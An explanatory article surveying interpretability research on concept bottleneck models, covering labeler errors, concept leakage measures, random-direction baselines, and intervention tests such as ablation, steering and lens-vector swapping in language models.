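Elements is an unusually hard test for these labelers because geometric shapes on a white background look nothing like the photographs they were trained on. The experiment shows that a bottleneck can classify perfectly with badly wrong concept scores, but it doesn't measure how common or severe this problem is on ordinary images.

Schmalwasser and colleagues found both causes of failure in CUB, the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used. When they learned bird concepts from Broden's general-purpose images, the concept error on the birds rose. Across pairings of the two datasets, the increase in error correlated with the distance d at above 0.85. For the first 50 concepts in CUB, the errors of all three labelers correlated significantly with the network's activations, while random flips produced no more correlations than chance. But Schmalwasser and colleagues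 don't report a true-rule test on birds, so we don't know how much these errors distort the scores.

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared model-made labels with the datasets' own annotations. Each cell gives the precision (how often a reported concept is present), then the recall (the share of present concepts that the labeler reports). Shapes3d contains artificial scenes, and CelebA contains celebrity photographs. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answered a yes-or-no question about each concept.

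| Labeler | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO again did badly on artificial scenes, but its labels for birds were very good. On the celebrity photographs in CelebA it did worse than CLIP, with both precision and recall below 0.6, so using photographs doesn't guarantee good labels. Some CelebA concepts, such as "attractive" and "big nose", are also matters of opinion.

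The bird labels may look better than they would in practice, because LLaVA's prompt included the species shown in each photograph. Grounding DINO would have had similar help if Debole and colleagues kept the rule of searching only for concepts on a class's list.

They then trained bottlenecks on these labels, using the same list of concepts for each design. On CUB, a label-free bottleneck identified species almost as well as one trained on human labels, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.69. But its average AUROC for the concepts was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the one trained on human labels. VLG-CBM was worse than the label-free bottleneck at identifying species, with an F1 score of 0.60, but much better at predicting the concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.79.

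Debole and colleagues don't explain why some of these AUROCs are below 0.5, the value for a useless score, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. A separate measure of whether each score carries information about only one concept gave the same order. On this measure, where 1 is the best value, the result was 0.75 with human labels, 0.60 for VLG-CBM and 0.19 for the label-free bottleneck.

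### Would better labels solve the problem?

Srivastava and colleagues argue that CLIP's whole-image scores cause the problem and that labels tied to visible regions fix it. The bird results support this, as does the Elements result, where replacing CLIP with DINOv3 raised the true rule's accuracy from 54 to 78 percent. The LLaVA model in these tests was also small, and newer vision-language models would probably do much better on colored shapes. Debole and colleagues accept that waiting for better models is an option, but note that larger ones cost more to run. They also suggest using the labeler's confidence during training and asking people to annotate the concepts with the worst labels.

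Other designs avoid a fixed concept list or CLIP. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that a list written by a language model doesn't account for what the image encoder can distinguish. Its method first finds directions in CLIP's image embeddings, then uses a multimodal model to name each one from its top images. This makes the concepts easier for the encoder to detect, but it brings back the problems of labeling from top images. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) doesn't use CLIP and reports better results than CLIP-based bottlenecks, but its headline result is about classification, so it doesn't establish that the scores match their names.

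Even human labels don't guarantee faithful scores. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". A model can then predict every concept correctly by identifying the species, without using the wings. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species labels match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. Concept accuracies near 97 percent, like those of Koh and colleagues, are therefore hard to explain unless the models use cues to the species. The individual annotations also contain mistakes, because only one person labeled each photograph.

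Saralajew and colleagues also covered the body part that a concept refers to, and the scores in concept embedding models barely changed. These models are a variant that represents each concept with a vector as well as a score. The paper cites a similar result by Jeon and colleagues, who deleted the relevant region and found that the scores of label-free bottlenecks kept 87 to 90 percent of their value. Even models that had to base each score on a small patch of the image often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail when trained on species labels.

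A better labeler would correct the labels of crows whose wings are hidden or not black. But if nearly every bird with black wings in the training set also has a black head, a head detector would match even perfect labels almost as well as a wing detector would.

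## Concept leakage: what the scores carry besides their names

A concept score can be right about its concept and still give the classifier information that the concept doesn't contain. Researchers call this concept leakage. It undermines the explanations that make bottlenecks attractive, because an explanation like "black wings, so probably a crow" leaves out whatever else the classifier got from the score.

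### How one score can identify four birds

Suppose a bottleneck has a single concept, "black wings", and must tell apart four equally common birds.

| Bird | Black wings? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | 0.83 |
| Raven | yes | 0.93 |
| Gull | no | 0.07 |
| Sparrow | no | 0.17 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the score gives the right yes or no for every bird. A classifier that receives only that answer has to guess between two birds, so it is right half the time. With the decimals, even a linear classifier can be right every time, by giving each bird its own range of scores. Choosing among four equally likely birds takes two bits, and the concept supplies one while the decimals leak the other.

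Such decimals arise unintentionally. A score usually depends on how far an image's activations lie from the boundary between images with the concept and images without it, and that distance varies with other things in the image. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of artificial points, centered at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. Only the upper two clusters have the concept. The clusters at −2 and 1 belong to one class and those at −1 and 2 to the other, so knowing whether a point has the concept doesn't help predict its class. Yet a classifier that used the soft scores was right 86 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to 50 percent when the scores were rounded to 0 or 1.

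The first demonstrations of leakage date from 2021. As Lockhart and colleagues recount, Margeloiu and colleagues found it in bottlenecks that train the concept detector and the classifier together, and Mahinpei and colleagues found it in bottlenecks that train the detector first. Mahinpei's team had a model sort handwritten digits into odd and even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", after removing every 3 and 4 from the data. The correct answer to both concepts was therefore always no, but the model still classified 69 percent of the digits correctly.

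### Random directions work too

Each extra concept gives the classifier another measurement of the network's activations. With enough of them, the classifier can reconstruct the activations, whatever the concepts are called.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derive this for a simple case. Let a be the vector of d activations, and suppose that it always lies in a flat subspace with m dimensions. Then a = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix with orthonormal columns and z is a list of m numbers. Now choose K directions at random and make them the rows of a matrix P. The "concept scores" are

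s = Pa = PUz.

If K is at least m, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1, so different activations always give different scores. The pseudoinverse of a matrix M with independent columns is M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, and multiplying by it recovers first z and then a:

z = (PU)⁺s, and therefore a = U(PU)⁺s.

If the network's original classifier has the weights W, a bottleneck classifier with the weights WU(PU)⁺ makes exactly the same predictions.

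For example, suppose a layer has three neurons and the third always equals the sum of the other two, so m = 2. Let the score for "pizza" be a₁ + a₃ and the score for "violin" be a₂ + 2a₃. If an image that shows neither a pizza nor a violin scores 7 for "pizza" and 13 for "violin", its activations must be (2, 3, 5). The two scores therefore contain all the information in the layer's activations.

Real activations rarely lie in an exactly flat subspace, but they often seem to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, enough random projections approximately preserve the distances between any finite set of points. A later version extends this to every point on a smooth surface. The number of projections it requires is proportional to the surface's dimension m and grows only with the logarithm of d, so K can be much smaller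 than d, although strongly curved surfaces need more projections. Images with different activations keep different scores, so a flexible enough classifier can still separate them. The lemma doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier is enough, as it is in the flat case.

Experiments support the theory. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the random directions fixed and trained only the final classifier. As they added directions, its accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

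Wang and Paschke (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Concept Flow Models*, using CLIP embeddings of random dictionary phrases. The named concepts in the table come from LaBo, a bottleneck that applies its classifier directly to CLIP's similarity scores for phrases written by a language model.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Named concepts | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
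| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet (everyday objects) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

Another list of named concepts, taken from a database of everyday knowledge, reached 69.0 percent on CIFAR-100, only half a point more than random phrases. The names help much more with birds, but that gap shows only that phrases about birds give more useful directions than random phrases do, not that the scores measure what the phrases describe.

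### Bird pizza

A concept bottleneck can stay accurate with meaningless concept names, even when each prediction uses only one or two concepts. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested VLG-CBM, the bottleneck that learns from Grounding DINO's labels. They replaced every concept name with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza". They included "bird" to make the detector more likely to find the concept in some images. The model still identified bird species about as well as the original network, which is right 77 percent of the time, using only about 1.5 concepts per prediction.

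This happens because VLG-CBM searches for a concept only in images of classes whose concept lists include it. If "bird pizza" is listed only for crows, photographs of all other birds get the label "absent". Every positive example is a crow, so the easiest way to predict "bird pizza" is to recognize crows. One such unit per species is enough to classify the birds.

When De Santis and colleagues searched for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real names. Accuracy was then slightly higher with real names than with random ones when each prediction used few concepts. The earlier accuracy was therefore poor evidence that the model relied on visible features of birds.

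### Measuring the surplus

Leakage can concern the class (concept-task leakage) or other concepts on the list (interconcept leakage). Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define a measure of the first. Let y be the class, c the true concepts and ĉ the scores. The leakage is

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the class. In the example with four birds, one bit of uncertainty remains once we know the true concept, and none remains once we also know the score, so the leakage is one bit.

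To estimate leakage, the researchers trained one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compared how well the two predicted the class. On artificial data, the estimate generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in. The estimate was sometimes negative, though the true value cannot be, and it depended on the kind of classifier used.

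Debole and colleagues measure interconcept leakage by training a model to predict the true concepts from the scores and checking how many concepts each score helps to predict. The best value is 1, which means each score carries information about only one concept. On celebrity photographs, a bottleneck trained on human labels got 0.74, while those trained on labels from other models got between 0.21 and 0.39. In the bottlenecks that used CLIP, "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were among the most entangled concepts.

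Debole and colleagues also test whether a bottleneck can predict the class from concepts that should be of little use. They sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For the first ℓ concepts, they train one linear classifier on the scores and another on the true labels. The gap is the first classifier's F1 score for the class minus the second's. They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k and compute

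LEAK = average of max(gap, 0) / (1 − average F1 with true labels).

Suppose the true labels give an F1 of 0.6 at every step and the scores give 0.8. LEAK is then 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the scores close half the gap between the true labels' F1 and a perfect F1 of 1.

The table gives LEAK, then the F1 score for the class when the model uses all its concepts. The task on Shapes3d is to say whether an artificial scene contains a red pill. The task on CelebA is to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, and the task on CUB is to identify a bird's species.

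| Bottleneck | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 0.18 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.95 | 0.10 / 0.69 |
| Trained on LLaVA's labels | 0.14 / 0.54 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.66 |
| LaBo | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.42 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.27 |
| Label-free | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.99 | 0.01 / 0.68 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.60 |

No bottleneck design leaks least in every case, and training on human labels doesn't prevent leakage. On CelebA, the scores for "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most in the bottleneck trained on human labels.

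A bottleneck can have a LEAK value near zero and still be bad. VLG-CBM has a low value on Shapes3d because its scores carry almost no information about the class, so its predictions are nearly random. The label-free bottleneck on CUB is more misleading because it identifies species almost as well as the bottleneck trained on human labels. Its LEAK is only 0.01, yet its scores match the named concepts very badly.

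This is possible because LEAK counts only what the scores add to the true concepts. Debole and colleagues note that the 112 true concepts in CUB are sufficient to infer the species. If they used the usual labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, a modest number of concepts would identify most birds and leave the scores little to add. The information measure is limited in the same way. If the true concepts determine the class, H(y | c) is 0 and so is the leakage, even if every unit is really a species detector. A low value should therefore be read alongside a direct test of the concept scores.

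### Leakage and unfaithful scores are separate problems

Scores can be unfaithful without leaking anything. If we swap the units for "red" and "blue" in a perfect bottleneck, both scores are wrong, but together they carry exactly the same information as before.

Conversely, faithful scores can leak. Suppose a bird's wings are partly hidden, and 0.83 is the correct probability that they are black given the image. If leaves often hide the wings of one species, an intermediate score is a clue to the species, and a classifier can learn to use it.

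Schmalwasser and colleagues found this second combination in their Elements experiment, which uses artificial shapes, colors and textures. A bottleneck trained on correctly labeled task pictures made no concept errors, but Schoen and colleagues' 2025 leakage measure, which takes the final classifier into account, still gave it 0.56. Bottlenecks with wrong scores got lower values, between 0.41 and 0.49. When the true rule replaced the learned classifier, the measure was zero by definition, even for bottlenecks with wrong scores. Removing leakage therefore doesn't correct the names, and the classifier can still use the surplus after the names are corrected.

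### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1. When Lockhart and colleagues replicated the digit task without 3s and 4s, rounding reduced accuracy from 67 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. But rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concept. In another of their artificial datasets, the concept is impossible to determine for one class and clear for the other. Accuracy on that dataset was nearly 100 percent with unrounded scores but 52 percent with rounded ones.

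As a compromise, they suggest running the detector many times with different neurons switched off at random, rounding each answer and averaging the results. This raised accuracy on the ambiguous data to 95 percent but left it at 50 percent on the four clusters, where only leakage could help. Averaging the answers without rounding them brought the leakage back. The information measure would count even the 95 percent as leakage, because the true concepts don't reveal the class in that dataset. Whether this is a fault depends on whether we want a score to reflect uncertainty.

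Rounding concept scores can make existing models less accurate. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained bottlenecks to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. With concepts labeled by CLIP, supplying the true concept values lowered the label-free bottleneck's accuracy by 15 points on average. Replacing its scores with its own yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by about as much, although it changed none of those answers, so the model had been relying on the decimals. Some of the drop may have occurred only because the classifier had learned from soft scores and was then given 0s and 1s.

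Concept scores rounded to yes or no can also leak, though Makonnen and colleagues cite evidence that they leak less. Eight yes-or-no scores have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code. Rounding also would not fix "bird pizza", because a unit that outputs yes for crows and no for other birds is already a species detector.

Limiting the number of concepts per prediction leaves less room for such codes. In VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues count the concepts with nonzero weights for each class. De Santis and colleagues instead count how many concepts account for 95 percent of a class's score, measuring each concept's contribution as the absolute value of its score times its weight. Their measure allows a large list of concepts while keeping each explanation short.

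They tested the limit on their own bottleneck, which takes its concepts from an SAE and has GPT-4.1 name and label them. With about five concepts per prediction, it identified 73.7 percent of birds, three percentage points below the network without a bottleneck. A label-free bottleneck identified 58.1 percent under the same limit. Random names did worse than real ones with about five concepts per prediction, but still much better than chance. Above about ten, they did about as well as real names. A limit on the number of concepts also fails completely when the labels depend on the class, as in the "bird pizza" experiment, which used only 1.5 concepts per prediction.

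Wang and Paschke split the bottleneck into a tree. A photograph of a cat might first go to "animal" rather than "vehicle", then to "domesticated", and finally to "cat". Each branching point has its own small set of concepts, so "side doors" can help separate vehicles from animals but not cats from dogs. To keep the classes separable, a flat bottleneck needs a number of random concepts roughly proportional to d, the length of the embedding, while a tree needs about that many at every branching point.

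On CIFAR-100, the tree reached 72.3 percent with named concepts and 62.0 percent with random phrases. That gap of about 10 points compares with 2.5 for the flat bottleneck. The tree makes random concepts less useful, but 62 percent is far above the 1 percent expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, the tree's advantage disappeared when each of its four branching points got as many random phrases as the whole flat model had. Adding branching points reduces leakage further, but with a fixed number of concepts it also lowers accuracy. The tree doesn't make the scores more faithful. In one example, "orange streaks" was active for a kingfisher that had none.

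Independent training goes further by training the final classifier on people's concept labels instead of the scores. The classifier then can't learn to use extra information encoded in the scores' exact values, although the scores still contain it. In the bird experiments by Koh and colleagues, independent training was about four percentage points less accurate than training both parts together. It also requires labels for every concept, which label-free designs are meant to avoid.

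### When the list is missing a concept

Some leakage may result from an incomplete concept list. Makonnen and colleagues point out that it occurs when the true concepts omit something in the image that is relevant to the class. If two birds differ only in leg color and the list doesn't mention legs, a classifier must either guess or use extra information in the other scores. On this view, the remedy is to add "leg color" to the list.

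The robot experiment offers some support. Skirzyński and colleagues compared an ordinary bottleneck with a concept embedding model, whose vectors have more room for extra information. With the complete list of relevant concepts, the two were about equally accurate, at 84.5 and 84.2 percent. When the list covered only six of the ten types of robot feet, the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy fell to 77.6 percent, while the embedding model's was 85.8 percent. The embeddings encoded the shape of the unlisted feet, but mostly in a form that the classifier couldn't use, so much of the embedding model's advantage probably came from other information.

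Leakage can therefore make a model more accurate when its concept list is incomplete, and Debole and colleagues leave open whether designers should always avoid it. But the user still sees an explanation that uses only the listed concepts, so it doesn't mention the feet. To address this, some designs give the classifier an extra input that is explicitly unnamed. This keeps the accuracy and lets the user see how much of a prediction the named concepts don't explain.

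Even with a complete list of concepts, the classifier may use extra information in the scores. In Elements, shape, color and texture fully determine the object, but the classifier trained on faithful scores still used extra information. If adding a suspected missing concept makes the drop in accuracy from rounding the scores much smaller, the list was probably part of the problem. The new concept needs correct labels, though, because even a meaningless one can raise accuracy by giving the classifier another measurement of the activations.

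## Testing labels by intervention

A classifier can use information that a concept's name leaves out. A unit can also carry exactly the information its label names without the network ever using it. Comparing labels with inputs cannot show whether the network uses that information, so researchers have to change the unit while the network is running and see what happens to the output.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

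Let h be a layer's state and d a direction of length 1 with the label "dog".

Ablation removes the direction from the state, h′ = h − (h·d)d, or sets a neuron's activation to zero. If the network uses the unit to represent dogs, ablation should make the network worse at tasks that involve dogs and leave it about as good at everything else.

Steering adds more of the direction d to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength. If the label "dog" is correct, the output should shift toward dogs.

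Swapping replaces one concept with another, either by exchanging their directions or by copying a unit's value from a run on a different input. This gives the most specific prediction, because many kinds of damage can make a network worse at recognizing dogs, but few will make it answer as if the dog were a cat.

### Testing GPT-4's labels for neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a set of labels by both observation and intervention in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. GPT-4 had written the labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, and each label was scored by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. For the first test, Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8.

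GPT-3.5 listed words that each label covers and put them into sentences. A search of a large body of text supplied words on which each neuron fires. On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the words their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 percent of the words on which the neurons fired. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The average F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. GPT-4 had scored all these labels highly, but its scores did not help identify the better ones, since their correlation with F1 was −0.1.

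The second test used tasks whose answer depends on the concept. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, putting verbs in the past tense and naming a country's capital. The team swapped the values of the neurons whose labels for the concept had the highest scores, then did the same with an equal number of random neurons and with the neurons that best tracked the concept's words.

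On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did no better than random ones, though neurons labeled as responding to numbers did somewhat better. The neurons that tracked the concept's words did much better than both the label-chosen and the random neurons, so the layers contained neurons with the right effects, but selecting by label missed them.

However, a claim about single neurons would have been hard to support even with good labels. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for about 80 percent of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping one neuron changed the answer in the predicted way.

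Some labels are also too vague to test. More than 30 percent of the labels in the collection contain the phrase "related to". Another vague label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", because it is unclear whether a response to question marks would count for or against it.

### One feature, two correct labels

A label can also fail an intervention test because it describes what activates the unit rather than what the unit does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it pushes the model toward the concept of war. The feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". "Business competition" is therefore a correct label for the feature's inputs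 but not for its effects, which "war" describes.

The paper compares three ways of producing labels. The usual method gives a language model the texts that most activate the feature. The second, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and has a language model summarize the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, so it uses no input texts. The third, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 short texts and summarizes the tokens whose scores change most.

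The researchers then tested each label in two ways. To test whether it described the feature's inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. To test whether it described the feature's effects, the researchers amplified the feature and two random ones, each separately, and collected the texts the network produced. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

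Labels from activating texts did better on the input test, and labels from output tokens did better on the effect test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points in some cases. Combining the methods generally worked best on both. A label that is far too broad can still pass the input test, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the effect test fairly noisy. But the pattern held for several models and for both neurons and SAE features.

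The researchers compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 percent of cases, and in 23 percent the output label was a broader version of the input label. In another 23 percent, they described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The remaining 13 percent had no clear connection.

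Output labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The team took 1,850 SAE features that had never been active on a large dataset and built prompts from their output tokens. These prompts activated 62 percent of the features trained on the model's running state, but only 9 percent of those trained on the outputs of its neuron layers. Most of the successful prompts contained a single word after the start-of-text marker, so the result shows that the features can fire, but not that they do so in normal use.

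### Which features can steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into two scores. They label each SAE feature with the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for its direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked token t from the list:

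P = (1 − rank(t)/vocabulary size) × probability(t).

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. A high score means the label correctly predicts what amplifying the feature will make the model write.

In two sizes of Gemma 2, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third, it was the other way around. Few features scored high on both.

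A feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary" as its top tokens and an input score of 0.82, but an output score of nearly zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 labelled "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The same geometric method produced both labels, and the geometry alone doesn't show whether a label describes what activates the feature or what the feature makes the model write.

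Steering works better when it uses only features with high output scores. When Arad and colleagues applied this filter to SAE features at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, scores on the AxBench steering benchmark rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at the other, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. They report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the filtered scores with earlier ones of 0.19 and 0.14. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at about 1.07.

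### Swapping lens vectors

The Jacobian lens gives every token a direction at each layer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also tested these directions by swapping them.

To replace "soccer" with "rugby", the method finds the amounts a and b for which av₁ + bv₂ comes closest to the state, where v₁ and v₂ are the lens vectors for the two words. It then exchanges the amounts:

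h′ = h + (b − a)v₁ + (a − b)v₂.

Everything in the state that can't be written in terms of these two vectors stays the same.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer" before the swap and "Rugby" after it. They repeated this for 14 categories, choosing targets outside the model's ten most likely answers. The swap brought the target into the model's top five answers on 88 percent of trials.

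The lens vectors are, by definition, the directions that tend to make the model produce particular words, so we should expect intervening on them to change its words, as Gurnee and colleagues say. The result confirms that the lens does what its construction implies, but it doesn't show that the model itself represents soccer this way.

They therefore built concept vectors without the lens. For soccer, they recorded the model's state just before it responded to "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then split the vector into its best approximation using 16 lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder. The approximation typically contains only 6 or 7 percent of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. The approximation brought the target into the top five on 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent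 for the remainder.

The two parts were scaled equally, so the first part didn't work just because it was a larger change. The remainder tests whether any direction carrying information about the concept would work. In a further control, the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, so that later layers couldn't convert the remainder into lens vectors. The remainder's effect then fell to zero.

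The controls don't fully answer the objection. The 16 lens vectors pick out the part of the concept vector that lies along word-producing directions, so we would still expect that part to change words. However, the rest of the concept vector contributes surprisingly little.

Another experiment shows that the vectors do more than force the model to output a word. The researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the "lightning" vector while the model read the question, it mentioned lightning only when it reached the part of its answer where the report belonged.

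### Swapping a step of the reasoning

The objection is weaker when the swapped word isn't the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, it answered 6, the number of legs on an ant. A vector that only made the model more likely to write "ant" would not have this effect. Over 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the answer that fits the new word the most likely one in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

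Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. If the first swap changed the answer because the "spider" vector contains a little of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built vectors for the hidden step without using the lens. They averaged states over prompts that hint at the same concept in different ways, then split the resulting vectors as before, this time using 25 lens vectors. The table compares the two experiments. The second used a stricter measure, which required the predicted answer to come first.

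| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target in top five | Two-step question: predicted answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector that lens vectors describe | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder matters more for reasoning than for naming. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the drop from 28 to 6 percent as evidence that its effect on reasoning also passes through the lens vectors. But holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in the state, where it may outweigh the new one. The result shows that the lens vectors have the stronger effect when they and the remainder represent different concepts, which is slightly weaker than showing that the remainder affects reasoning only through the lens vectors.

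A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. In a test with 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They mostly failed where the original word was only weakly present in the model's state, as with numbers.

The effect also depends on the task, so a claim about effects has to specify the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" left the model continuing a passage in Spanish, but when the model was asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the same swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

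### Readable in two places, used in one

A label may also have to specify the place in the text. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The model answers "Austin", and "Texas" appears in the Jacobian lens's readings at two tokens. At "Dallas", it is among the top readings from about layer 6. At the last token, "is", it appears at layer 23, three layers before "Austin".

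The researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" at each place by removing the "Texas" direction and adding the "California" direction at up to four times the strength. Doing this at "Dallas" changed the answer to "Sacramento". Doing it at the last token made the model answer "California" instead of naming its capital.

They repeated this for other U.S. cities and for cities around the world, swapping countries instead of states. The table gives the share of swaps that produced the new capital.

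| Swap | U.S. cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| State or country, at the city's name | 92% | 98% |
| Same, with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| The city itself, at its name | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random changes never succeeded. The swap did about as well as copying the whole state at the city's name from a prompt about another city, which the researchers used as an upper bound.

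Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model uses the "Texas" at the city's name to work out the capital, and that the "Texas" at the last token is readable but not used. The label is equally accurate at both positions as a description of what the lens reads, but it describes a step in the model's reasoning only at the city's name. The evidence covers one small model and only questions it answered correctly, 25 about the U.S. and 30 about the rest of the world.

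The comparison of lenses helps explain the California answer. In Gemma's middle layers, the logit-lens and Jacobian-lens directions for the same word are almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8. In a simpler test with questions about capitals, adding the logit-lens direction at the last token, from early layers on, made the model output the chosen word. Swapping one country for another at the country's name worked much better with the Jacobian-lens directions. So the logit-lens direction for "Japan" makes the model write "Japan", while the Jacobian-lens direction makes it process later tokens as if the country were Japan. In the late layers, the two directions converge, and editing either mostly changes the next word.

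Reading a concept from a model's activations, without editing them, doesn't show whether the model uses that concept. Zahedi and colleagues found that on many questions Gemma answers step by step, they could read the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. They didn't swap that answer for another, so they don't claim that the written steps are redundant.

An answer that can be read clearly from a model's state may not be the model's decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied the moment just before a model names a wrong candidate in its written reasoning. A small classifier identified the upcoming candidate from one Qwen model's state 97 percent of the time. A similar classifier identified the final answer only 22 percent of the time, close to the 19 percent expected by chance. The final answer was easier to read, however,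 with another model, task and type of classifier.

### When interventions mislead

Interventions can put a model in states it never reaches in normal use. The model that wrote "school" over and over was probably in such a state, so its behavior is weak evidence about how it normally works. Setting a neuron to zero can cause the same problem if its usual value is near 5. The safest replacement is a value that the model produced on a real input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues try to limit the problem by choosing each intervention's strength so that every feature changes the model's next-word probabilities by a fixed amount. A random change of the same size is a useful control for general disruption.

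A swap can also succeed by activating a dormant pathway, a connection that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Suppose a state has two entries. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would output "dog" if it were positive and "cat" if it were negative. The activation along the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 is 0.71 for dogs and −0.71 for cats, so d looks like a perfect dog detector.

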